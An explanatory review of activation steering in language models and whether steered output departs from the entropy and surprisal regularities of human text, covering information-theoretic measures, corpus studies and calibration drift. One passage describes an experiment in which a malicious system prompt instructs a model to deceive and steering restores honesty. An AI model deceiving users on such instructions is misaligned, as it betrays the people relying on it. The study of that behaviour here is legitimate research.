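# Do steered language models depart from the entropy regularities of human text?

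## Activation steering and the measures of information per token

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, while it generates text. The trained weights stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful, less toxic, less sycophantic, or prone to writing about weddings. It takes little compute and often works, but steering strongly enough tends to ruin the text.

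Linguists have proposed that human writing carries information at a fairly steady rate. Entropy rate constancy is the claim that the information per word, given everything that came before, stays about level through a text. Uniform information density is the related hypothesis that speakers tend to spread information evenly across what they say. The question is whether steered text loses this steadiness, and whether the loss is a reliable sign of damage. Papers on steering use the word "perplexity" for at least three different measurements, so the terms need defining before the evidence can be interpreted.

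### How a model produces the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

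To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Many experimenters lower the sampling temperature, which sharpens the distribution, or use top-p (nucleus) sampling, which discards the least probable tokens. Either choice makes the output more predictable than sampling from the model's raw probabilities would, with or without steering.

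Inside the model, each token position carries a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model). A stack of layers processes this vector. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

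p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σᵧ exp(z(y))

### The steering update

Steering interrupts this computation partway. At a chosen layer, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α the steering strength. The remaining layers then process the altered vector, and the change reaches the scores z only after everything those layers do to it. Setting α to zero gives back the unsteered model, and a negative α pushes the other way.

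An early version of the method came in 2023 from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition*. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations as v. A single pair gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs instead:

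v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(promptᵢ, positive answer) − h(promptᵢ, negative answer)]

Their pairs were multiple-choice questions, identical except for the final answer letter, "A" or "B". One letter stood for the behaviour they wanted, such as sycophancy, and the other for its opposite. They recorded the activations at the answer letter, and the averaging cancels most of what the two prompts share. During generation they added v at every position after the user's prompt. They tried large multipliers but gave them up because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the resulting text worse.

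*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) still uses the difference-of-means recipe. The steering vector v has unit length and is added to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position. Decoding is greedy, so any difference between two outputs comes from α rather than chance. A run at α = 0 is the control.

A value of α means little outside the experiment it comes from, so text that collapses at α = 200 in one experiment may collapse at a different value in another. One reason is that papers scale v differently. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves v at whatever length the averaging produces, while *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales v so that α = 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the two kinds of example. Activations also differ in size between models. *Steering grids for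 sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths at the steered layer of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A push of length 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the average activation's length in that Llama model and less than one per cent of it in the Qwen model.

Several variants replace the plain addition:

- A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few "features", many of them recognisable concepts, and the experimenter steers by fixing one feature at a chosen value, as Jørgensen and Hansen do, or by using its direction as v.
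- Rotation, the method of *Angular Steering* (2025), turns h toward a target direction while preserving its length (its norm), whereas addition changes both direction and length, as Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, point out.
- Learned maps, such as the one Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, propose, replace each activation a with ωa + β, where the fitting procedure chooses ω and β to make activations from unwanted text resemble those from wanted text.
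- Selective steering, which Herbster and colleagues favour, leaves a token alone if its activation already lies on the desired side of a boundary.

### Surprisal, entropy and their relatives

Write c for the context, meaning all the tokens so far. The surprisal of the token x that actually occurred is

s(x) = −log p(x | c)

A token that was certain to occur has zero surprisal, and an improbable one has a lot. Next-token entropy is the average surprisal the model's own distribution implies before anyone knows which token will come:

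H = −Σₓ p(x | c) log p(x | c)

Surprisal and entropy are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Surprisal is computed for the token that occurred, whereas entropy is computed over the whole distribution of possible tokens and does not depend on which one the program picks.

Take the sentence "Birds can fly." and a toy model with invented probabilities.

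| Token | Options at this point | Surprisal (bits) | Next-token entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 64 possible openings, 1/64 each | 6 | 6 |
| can | can, eat, sing, migrate, 1/4 each | 2 | 2 |
| fly | fly 1/2, sing 1/4, swim 1/8, dive 1/8 | 1 | 1.75 |
| . | full stop 1/2, south 1/4, away 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |

The entropy in the third row is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. "Fly" was the most likely option, so its surprisal was below that average, while "swim" would have had a surprisal of 3 bits. The sentence's surprisal profile, which plots surprisal against position, is 6, 2, 1, 1.

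Perplexity summarizes such a profile in one number, the exponential of the average surprisal. The sentence averages 2.5 bits per token, or 1.73 nats, so its perplexity is 2 to the power 2.5 (equivalently, e to the power 1.73), about 5.7. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Some papers report the average surprisal instead and call it cross-entropy.

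The entropy rate is the long-run version, a property of a source of text and not of any one text:

entropy rate = lim (1/n) H(X₁, …, Xₙ) as n grows without limit

Here H(X₁, …, Xₙ) is the joint entropy of the first n tokens. Nobody can observe the limit, so researchers estimate it from finite samples using a model.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q:

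KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes the answer.

Suppose we steer the toy model toward water, so that the options after "Birds can" become swim 1/2, dive 1/4, fly 1/8 and sing 1/8. The entropy is still 1.75 bits, because the same four probabilities are now assigned to different words. The KL divergence of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is 0.875 bits. Steering can therefore change a model's behaviour a lot while leaving its entropy unchanged. A token's surprisal also depends on which model is used to score it, and "swim" has 1 bit under the steered model and 3 bits under the unsteered one.

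### Which model does the scoring

The steered model's own next-token entropy, H, measures how widely it spreads probability across possible tokens at each step. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, track it over the first thirty generated tokens as a "branching factor", exp(H). This is the most direct way to see whether steering narrows or widens the model's options, and it requires no second model. However, it does not measure whether those options are good. Jafari and colleagues note that entropy can rise because probability has moved sensibly toward the target concept or because the distribution has become flat and uninformative. They also compute entropy over only the N most probable tokens, which caps it at log N and would understate a collapse that scatters probability across the whole vocabulary.

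Another measure is the surprisal of the steered model's text under that same steered model. With plain sampling, this adds little to the entropy measurement because the average surprisal will be close to the average entropy. With greedy decoding, surprisal can never exceed entropy at any step. The measure is useful for detecting loops, since repeated text becomes nearly certain under the model. However, steering distorts both the text and the probabilities used to score it, so strange text may still have low surprisal.

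Scoring the steered text under the unsteered model removes that blind spot. Herbster and colleagues do this for the first 50 tokens of each response, so that long and short answers are comparable, and score the unsteered model's own answers the same way as a baseline. The result measures how likely the text is under the original model. It also penalises successful steering, at least when the aim is something the original model would rarely do. For example, text about weddings will have high surprisal under the original model if the prompt is unrelated to weddings. Herbster and colleagues partly avoid this problem by steering a model back toward honesty after a malicious system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) has told it to deceive. They then score the answers with the unsteered model under an honest prompt, so good steering should lower the surprisal.

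Scoring text with a third model that has no part in the experiment allows different models and steering methods to be compared on the same scale. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses OLMo2-13B for this, because the effect of steering on a model's own probabilities isn't known in advance. The scores still reflect the scoring model's own biases. In the paper's examples, a passage that repeats "carrots are carrot" over and over has a perplexity of 4.29 (about 2.1 bits per token), while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" has a perplexity of 50.31 (about 5.7 bits). The question scores far worse than the gibberish because it is short and uses "carrot" in an unusual context.

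The third model seems the best choice for comparing steered text with human writing, and the unsteered model is a fair second. Either model can score both kinds of text, and neither is distorted by the steering under study.

Much of the steering literature instead reports how well the steered model predicts text that humans wrote. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, calibrate steering strength on ordinary web text, using cross-entropy and the KL divergence between the model's predictions after and before the intervention. Aparin and Gaintseva compute the steered model's perplexity on 200 passages from Wikipedia articles and divide by the unsteered value. Turner and colleagues use a similar ratio to check that a wedding vector improves prediction of wedding-related documents without worsening prediction of other documents. None of these tests measures text that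 the steered model generated. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) treats very large values as a hint that the model's general abilities have suffered, which is a reasonable guess, though the values measure only prediction.

### Two questions and three kinds of harm

Even if steering changes the surprisal profile, that change does not necessarily indicate harm. Steering a model toward poetry, for example, could well alter the profile and still produce decent poems. Behaviour can also change considerably while entropy stays the same, as the toy model's swimming birds show.

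Most of the scores above can't settle the statistical question because they average surprisal over tokens, which hides how much it varies. A text whose surprisal runs 1, 1, 5, 5 has the same perplexity as one that runs 3, 3, 3, 3, though only the second is steady. The step-by-step curves of Jafari and colleagues come closer to showing this variation, but they cover only thirty tokens and plot entropy instead of surprisal, with no human text for comparison. No published study appears to compare the full surprisal profiles of steered and human text, so any verdict on steadiness has to rest partly on inference.

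"Harm" also covers three different things: incoherence, repetition and capability loss. A text is incoherent if its grammar is broken, its sentences do not follow from one another, or it makes no sense. Researchers usually measure this by asking another language model to rate the text, and Herbster and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100. Repetition is easier to measure. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, drops when a text repeats itself. In long conversations, Herbster and colleagues also count how many sentences and four-token sequences recur from earlier turns. Capability loss is a decline on tasks unrelated to the steered behaviour, usually measured with benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects.

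These harms don't always occur together. When Herbster and colleagues added a fixed vector to make Llama-3.3-70B more honest, the best setting scored 89 for coherence, only slightly below the 95 of the unsteered model under an honest prompt. Yet scores fell on all three of their capability benchmarks, and in longer conversations the model repeated itself more under this method than under the selective ones. Macocco and colleagues object that MMLU's multiple-choice format cannot detect changes in how a model writes, so a model could also keep its score while its prose got worse.

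Each harm should also affect surprisal differently. Nonsense should raise the surprisal that an outside model assigns to the text, a loop should lower it, and a wrong answer in fluent prose may not change it.

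## How constant the information rate of human text is

In *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, Genzel and Charniak (2002) proposed that the entropy rate of text is constant. No language model of the time could use all the preceding text in a document, so they argued for this indirectly.

### The argument from rising local entropy

Genzel and Charniak had n-gram models, which predict a word from the few words just before it. A trigram model, for instance, uses the previous two. Call those nearby words L, everything earlier C, and the next word X. Then

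H(X | C, L) = H(X | L) − I(X; C | L)

The left side is the uncertainty about the next word given the full context, which is what the claim concerns. H(X | L) is the uncertainty given only the nearby words. I(X; C | L) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which the earlier text reduces that uncertainty.

As a document goes on, the earlier text grows and should become more useful. By the tenth page, a reader knows the topic and the people involved. The term on the far right therefore rises, and the left side can stay level only if H(X | L) rises by the same amount. An n-gram model can estimate H(X | L). Genzel and Charniak found that H(X | L) did rise with position in the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English newspaper articles.

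Two years later, Keller's *The Entropy Rate Principle as a Predictor of Processing Effort* found the same rise in individual sentences as well as in averages. But part of the rise was an artifact of sentence length, which also varies with position in the text.

Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) identify a bigger gap in the argument in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*. Constancy predicts that local entropy won't fall, but a rise in local entropy doesn't establish constancy. Suppose local entropy rises from 7 bits near the start of a document to 8 bits later on. Full-context entropy stays level only if knowing the earlier text removes exactly one more bit of uncertainty than it did near the start. If it removes two more bits, full-context entropy falls by one bit, and if it removes only half a bit more, full-context entropy rises by half a bit.

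### Retesting with neural models

Neural language models can condition on hundreds of earlier words, so Verma and colleagues could estimate the left side directly. They used articles from the New York Times (1987 to 2007), online news from after 2018, and the Arabic newspaper Al-Ittihad. They included the post-2018 articles because GPT-2, their main scoring model, had finished training by then and could not have memorised them. They further trained GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on each English collection, and an Arabic counterpart on the Arabic articles. Then they averaged surprisal at each word position across unseen articles, up to the 500th word.

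A trigram model reproduced the old result, with entropy rising in each collection. Under the neural models, by contrast, surprisal fell steeply over the opening words in all three collections. In the post-2018 news, it then rose a little and stayed roughly level. In the New York Times, it kept falling, but more and more slowly. In the Arabic articles, it rose slowly before falling again. Larger models had lower surprisal on the New York Times articles, but the decline appeared at every model size, and the much larger GPT-3 showed a similar trend on a sample of 1,000 articles.

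Verma and colleagues also ran a Mann-Kendall test, which checks whether a series tends to rise or fall without assuming any particular shape. Surprisal trended downward in twelve of the thirteen neural-model conditions, though two of those trends were not statistically significant, and it rose in the Arabic model with further training. They put little weight on the test because its result depends on where the series is cut off. Showing the model an article's headline also changed the results, making the first words much easier to predict but having little effect after the first hundred.

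Verma and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence for constancy, but that whether their results contradict it is a matter of interpretation, since most of the departure is at the beginnings of documents. That seems right. A constant rate describes the first hundred words poorly but the next four hundred tolerably well, and Cao, Valiant and Liang also found nearly level log loss on human text. Verma and colleagues also suggest that the rate may be steadier for human readers, who forget some of what they have read. That might make constancy defensible as a theory about people, but it doesn't help anyone who measures text with a language model, which has its whole context window available.

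### Hilberg's law

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about the next element once the earlier ones are known, and statistical work on long texts had already given reasons to expect it to fall. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon published an experiment in which people guessed the next character of an English text after reading passages of various lengths. Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed the results in 1990 and found that the conditional entropy of the nth character fell roughly with the square root of n:

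H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) ≈ A · n^(−β), with β ≈ ½

Here A is a positive constant. Strict constancy requires β = 0, so Ferrer-i-Cancho, Dębowski and Moscoso del Prado Martín argue in *Constant conditional entropy and related hypotheses* (2013) that the two are incompatible.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues think it unlikely that the true entropy is constant and only the estimates fall. An imperfect predictor overestimates entropy, so the errors should be positive. If the true entropy stayed at its initial value while the estimates fell below it, the errors would be negative. They would also have to keep decreasing as the context grows, but a shortage of data, one large source of error, usually gets worse with longer contexts.

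Taken literally, Hilberg's law implies that text eventually becomes perfectly predictable. Ferrer-i-Cancho and colleagues therefore prefer a version with a small floor h, so that the entropy falls toward h and not toward zero:

H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁) ≈ A · n^(−β) + h

The first n characters of a text carry a total of about 2A√n + hn bits. If the information rate were constant, the total would be n · H(X₁), which is a straight line. Estimates from an English novel fit the curve 2A√n + hn, and totals for many other languages also grow more slowly than a straight line.

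With the floor h included, the law is easy to reconcile with the curves from neural models. The excess over h is A at the first character, A/10 at the hundredth and A/20 at the four-hundredth. So 90% of the total decline happens in the first hundred characters, and only another 5% in the next three hundred. Measured after the opening, the rate will therefore look nearly constant. This is an extrapolation, since Hilberg's fit covered contexts of at most about 100 characters.

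Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, followed the decline much further. They scored long stretches of web text with four language models and found that average surprisal was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters. The decline was much slower than the early data would suggest. Wikipedia articles behaved similarly, while poems had higher surprisal and seemed to level off.

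About half of the decline in entropy came from a growing share of tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty. Long human texts therefore contain many tokens with almost no surprisal, so a few such tokens late in a steered text aren't evidence of a loop.

### Uniform information density and its measures

Uniform information density concerns how information varies within each document, rather than the averages over many documents that constancy describes. Under this hypothesis, speakers should tend to choose the more even of two ways to say the same thing. For example, English speakers can say "the film we saw" or "the film that we saw". Without "that", the word "we" both marks the start of a new clause and identifies its subject. Adding "that" spreads this information over two words.

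One justification is that a listener can take in only so much at a time, so the most efficient speech stays close to that limit without exceeding it. Another concerns effort. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, use a formula in which the effort of processing a sentence of N words grows faster than surprisal:

effort ∝ Σₜ sₜᵏ + c · N, with k > 1

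Here sₜ is the surprisal of word t and c is a positive constant. Suppose k is 2 and a sentence has to convey 8 bits in four words. For an even profile of 2, 2, 2, 2, the sum of sₜᵏ is 16, while for 1, 1, 1, 5 it is 28. If k were 1, both sums would be 8 and there would be no reason to prefer the even profile. Local typicality, a criterion for choosing tokens during generation, is based on the same hypothesis.

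Researchers mostly measure uniformity in two ways. The global measure is the variance of surprisal around the text's own mean μ, and the local measure is the average squared change from one word to the next:

global = (1/N) Σₜ (sₜ − μ)²

local = (1/(N − 1)) Σₜ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁)²

A lower value means a more uniform text. The toy sentence "Birds can fly." has a surprisal profile of 6, 2, 1, 1 bits, which gives a mean of 2.5, a global value of 4.25 and a local value of about 5.7. Reordering the profile to 6, 1, 2, 1 does not change the global value but raises the local value to 9.

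Meister and colleagues tested whether uniformity predicts which English sentences people find acceptable, using two sets of human judgments, CoLA and BNC, and surprisal from several models. For every model except an n-gram model, a value of k above 1 predicted acceptability significantly better than k = 1, as the hypothesis implies. The table gives their results with GPT-2. Each number is the improvement in predicting a held-out judgment, in hundredths of a nat, over a baseline without surprisal.

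| Predictor | CoLA | BNC |
|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal (k = 1) | 5.28 | 13.89 |
| Surprisal raised to the power 1.5 | 6.18 | 14.22 |
| Variance around the average for the whole language | 5.64 | 11.26 |
| Variance around the sentence's own mean (global measure) | 1.86 | 7.56 |
| Change between neighbouring words (local measure) | 1.44 | 4.88 |

Total surprisal provides most of the predictive power, and uniformity adds a modest amount. The two standard measures of uniformity perform worst, probably because surprisal can vary very little around a sentence's own mean even when every word is improbable. Measuring deviation from the language's average surprisal detects such sentences. Steered text could have the same problem, with consistently improbable words.

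The support also comes only from judgments of single sentences. Meister and colleagues found no significant evidence in reading times that k exceeds 1, and *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024) cites a larger study by Shain and colleagues as refuting the effect for sentence reading times.

### The contours of human discourse

Surprisal rises and falls within real documents, and some of this variation is predictable. In *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tried to predict each token's surprisal from its position in the text's discourse structure. They used 347 Wall Street Journal articles and 256 Spanish specialist texts that linguists had divided into units of roughly a clause. The linguists had grouped these units into a tree according to how they relate, such as whether one elaborates on another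 or states its consequence.

Position helped predict surprisal in both languages, even after controlling for the token's length and the surprisal of the token before it. The detailed tree predicted surprisal better than the ordinary division into sentences and paragraphs did. The effect is small, and most of the fluctuation remains unexplained. The paper also gives several reasons a writer might want an uneven rate, such as holding a reader's attention with something unexpected or repeating a difficult point, which suggests that perfect uniformity would be a strange target even for a good writer.

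Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) tested whether surprisal rises and falls periodically in a follow-up paper, *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*. They fitted sums of sine and cosine curves to surprisal in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese, scaling each curve to the length of the clause, sentence or paragraph it covered. They found periodic patterns in all six languages, and the strongest waves completed one cycle per clause-like unit. This is compatible with a weak form of uniform information density, in which surprisal keeps returning to an average, but the returns follow a regular pattern that variance alone would not show.

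How uniform a text looks also depends on the context given to the scoring model. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) tests this on image captions in 30 languages and illustrated stories in 13, comparing surprisal with and without the picture and, for the stories, with and without the preceding text. Adding the picture lowered both the global and the local measure of variation in surprisal for captions in nearly every language. Both measures rose for Telugu and the local one rose for Arabic, possibly because the model handles those languages less well. In the stories, earlier text lowered the variance more than pictures did, and the two together lowered it most.

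In the stories, variance stayed fairly flat from one paragraph to the next when the model was given each paragraph alone. When the model was also given all the preceding text, variance dropped markedly over the first few paragraphs and then levelled off. Context helped most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, where surprisal tends to peak.

However, these measures can give conflicting results. For the caption "A polar bear is swimming", the picture cut average surprisal from 4.44 to 2.55 but left the standard deviation almost unchanged, at about 4.4. The coefficient of variation, the ratio of standard deviation to mean, rose from 1.01 to 1.74, so the caption became much less even relative to its mean. In the caption data, this ratio rose in every language, while the variance usually fell. The stories gave more consistent results. Steering that makes text more predictable overall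 may also reduce its variance, which would make the text look more uniform even if it were no more evenly paced.

### Scrambled text has a constant entropy rate

Ferrer-i-Cancho (2017) notes that it is easy to produce a text that satisfies constancy perfectly: take a real one and shuffle its words. In ordinary prose each word helps to predict the next. Shuffling destroys those connections, so every word becomes, in effect, an independent draw from the same pool, no matter how many words came before it:

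H(Xᵢ | X₁, …, Xᵢ₋₁) = H(X) for every i

A long text could consist of half "the", a quarter "dog" and a quarter "barked", with "the" always followed by one of the other two words. A reader can use this pattern to predict the next word. Shuffling the words removes the pattern. The entropy is then ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits at every word, from the first to the thousandth, even though the text is gibberish.

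Repetitive text can also have a constant information rate. In the sequence "aaaaaa…" the next letter is always certain, so the entropy is zero throughout. The same is true of "abcabcabc…" if it always starts with "a". If it is equally likely to start with any of the three letters, the first letter carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the rest carry none.

| Sequence | Entropy given everything before | Surprisal within the text |
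|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | Falls steeply, then slowly | Uneven, partly following the discourse structure |
| Shuffled prose | High and level | Uneven, with common and rare words in random order |
| One symbol repeated | Zero and level | Perfectly uniform |
| A repeated block | Zero after the first symbol at most | Perfectly uniform after the first symbol |

The information rate is constant both in sequences where earlier words don't help predict the next word and in sequences where they make it certain. Ordinary prose lies between these extremes, and its rate is only roughly constant. A steady rate is therefore an unreliable check on steered models, because strong steering can reduce text to word salad or endless loops, and this broken output could have a flatter entropy curve than good text.

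Testing for uniform information density only partly solves the problem. Shuffled prose fails the test because rare words still carry far more surprisal than common ones, but text that repeats in a loop gets the best possible score on both the global and local measures. The height of the information-rate curve is more informative because it separates both shuffled and looping text from ordinary prose.

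In practice, the scoring model would be trained on normal prose and would predict the shuffled words as if they were in normal order, so it would give the text even more surprisal than the calculation above implies. The curve might also slope downward for a while as the model adapted to the text's vocabulary, rather than staying level as it does in theory. The high surprisal of shuffled text would still distinguish it from normal prose.

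### A fair baseline for steered text

The average information rate of human text depends on the kind of writing. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to score 925 human-written stories from Reddit and found an average of 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) per token, which is a perplexity of about 13. In samples of 50 texts each, children's stories had lower rates and modern poetry had the highest.

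Zhong and colleagues connect these differences to the structure of the texts. They had a language model divide each text into chunks, then repeatedly divide those chunks until it reached single tokens. The best-fitting maximum number of chunks per division was two or three for children's stories, four for the Reddit fiction and six for poetry. A simple mathematical model of random division predicts a higher entropy rate when this maximum is larger, and its predictions were close to the measured rates. A difference in entropy rate between two texts may therefore reflect how they are organised rather than a fault in either.

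Individual Reddit stories also varied around their average, and short ones varied more than long ones. Some of the variation between genres may come from the scoring model. Scheibner and colleagues could not tell whether their genre differences came from the writing itself or from how much of each genre the models had seen in training.

Steered text should therefore be compared with the range of surprisal found in human texts, rather than with a constant rate. This range can be measured by scoring human texts of the same genre with the same model and comparable preceding context, then recording where most of them fall at each position. The range will start high, drop quickly and then decline slowly. Steered text departs from human text if its surprisal leaves this range in either direction, or if it varies much more or much less than that of the human texts. This standard is an inference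 from the corpus studies.

The choice of genre has to follow the aim of the steering, so the output of a model steered toward poetry belongs beside poems.

Position matters most for short outputs, such as the thirty tokens that Jafari and colleagues tracked or the fifty that Herbster and colleagues scored. Surprisal in human news articles falls fastest at the beginning, so a falling curve over so few tokens doesn't indicate damage. The band also has to be wide at these lengths, because short human texts differ so much from one another.

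## Entropy in text written by unsteered models

A language model's text can differ from human text even without steering, so steering may not be the cause when steered text falls outside the human range. Finding out requires measuring the unsteered model's text as well. Unsteered text can be either more or less predictable than human text. Text sampled from a model's raw probabilities tends to become less predictable as it goes on. Post-trained models, which have been trained further to follow instructions or act as assistants, usually have far fewer plausible options at each step than the models they came from.

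### Upward drift during generation

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares a model's perplexity on human text with the exponential of its next-token entropy while it writes its own text. If a model had learned the distribution of human text exactly, its writing would be statistically the same as human writing, and the two numbers would agree at every position.

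Each model continued passages of human text more than 500 times, sampling from its full distribution, and Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy at the 700th token. The first two models are LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, and the other two are transformers, the kind used today.

| Model | Training text | Perplexity on human text | Exponentiated entropy of its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
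| LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| Larger LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | Web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

For GPT-2, the gap is between about 4.6 and 5.9 bits per token. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the human figure comes from several New York Times articles.

A model can predict human text very well and still drift like this. Suppose its predictions differ from the true distribution by ε nats of KL divergence per token. Over a long text of T tokens, with a vocabulary of M tokens, Braverman and colleagues prove that the gap between the two quantities (measured in nats) can be as large as roughly

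√(2εT) · log M

The bound grows with length because a small chance of failure at each token adds up over a long text. In the worst case, a model writes perfectly but has a 1 in 1,000 chance, at each token, of switching permanently to random words. On human text, this flaw raises the model's cross-entropy by only about 0.001 nats per token, which nobody would notice. But when the model generates its own text, about 63% of texts have switched to random words by the thousandth token.

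### Entropy calibration in larger models

GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the drift might have disappeared as models grew. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested this on 19 models from four families (Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), with between 410 million and 72 billion parameters. At each position t they compared

Hₜ = the average surprisal of token t over texts the model writes

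Lₜ = the average surprisal of token t over texts that people wrote

with the model itself doing the scoring in both cases. Hₜ is the model's entropy, and Lₜ is its log loss. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal on average over the whole text. The calibration error is the difference between them.

Cao and colleagues had the models complete Wikipedia articles, stories from a Reddit writing forum and solutions to programming problems. For each dataset, they used 5,000 examples, gave the model 128 tokens of the human text and let it write up to 1,024 more. Log loss on the human versions stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. Entropy in the models' own versions started close to the log loss and then climbed. On prose, entropy climbed about as fast in large models as in small ones.

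Cao and colleagues scored excerpts with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones, and found that the score dropped when entropy was too high or too low. Among samples from Qwen2.5-14B, an excerpt averaging 7.6 nats per token is a jumble of web code and broken characters, while those around 2.5 nats are readable encyclopedia prose. One at 0.55 nats is a numbered list of tropical storms, and one at 0.07 is a fluent article about an episode of *The Office*. Cao and colleagues describe the low-entropy samples as either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data, so text with very low entropy can still read well when it is copied.

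### How rare tokens cause drift

Cao and colleagues explain the drift with a deliberately simple model. In training, it stores m tokens drawn from a vocabulary in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A larger α means that rare tokens make up less of the text. The model then writes by drawing tokens at random from its store. If it ever draws a token that it saw only once in training, it derails, and every later token comes from a distribution with C more nats of entropy. With a chance q of derailing at each step, the expected entropy at step t is

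Hₜ = H₀ + [1 − (1 − q)ᵗ] · C ≈ H₀ + q · t · C

The approximation holds while q · t is small. If q were 1 in 10,000 and C were 5 nats (both invented values), entropy would have risen by about half a nat by the thousandth token.

More training data helps only by making q smaller, and for large m it does so at the rate

q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

When α is 1.5, the exponent is −⅓, so ten times as much data cuts the chance of derailing by slightly more than half. When α is close to 1, as it is for ordinary prose, the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps, because the larger sample makes some tokens familiar but also brings in new ones that occur only once. Real models don't store counts of single tokens, but Cao and colleagues suppose that ideas and phrases have a similar long tail of rare cases.

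The table compares the predicted exponents with the measured ones. The measured exponents describe how calibration error changes with model size, assuming developers increase data and size together.

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Pythia and Llama 2 | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
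| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

Averaged over all the models, the exponent is about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. A model ten times larger would have about 11% less calibration error on prose and about 50% less on code. The theory correctly predicts the contrast between prose and code, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to confirm it. The theory also doesn't explain why the newer models improve faster with size. Cao and colleagues suspect that the training data changed, but most of the developers keep their data private.

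People still get long, coherent answers from these models every day, partly because most software discards improbable tokens or lowers the temperature, and partly because the models have been post-trained.

### Post-training and the branching factor

Cao and colleagues found the opposite problem when they repeated the comparison with instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and in the largest models entropy fell below log loss. Lowering the temperature of the original model had a similar effect. Llama 3 was the exception, as instruction tuning seemed to increase its excess entropy. Cao and colleagues suspect that the software split text into tokens incorrectly for those models, so this exception may not be real.

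Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing with the branching factor, the exponential of next-token entropy averaged over the whole response. They sampled at a temperature of 1 from only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, and computed entropy over those tokens. Across tasks such as exam questions, news and stories, base models had branching factors two to five times as high as their post-trained versions. At the start of a response, the gap could be tenfold (12 versus 1.2). Post-training affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

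No single stage of post-training accounts for all of this. Yang and colleagues compared two stages using intermediate versions of OLMo-2 published by its developers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. On story writing, fine-tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%.

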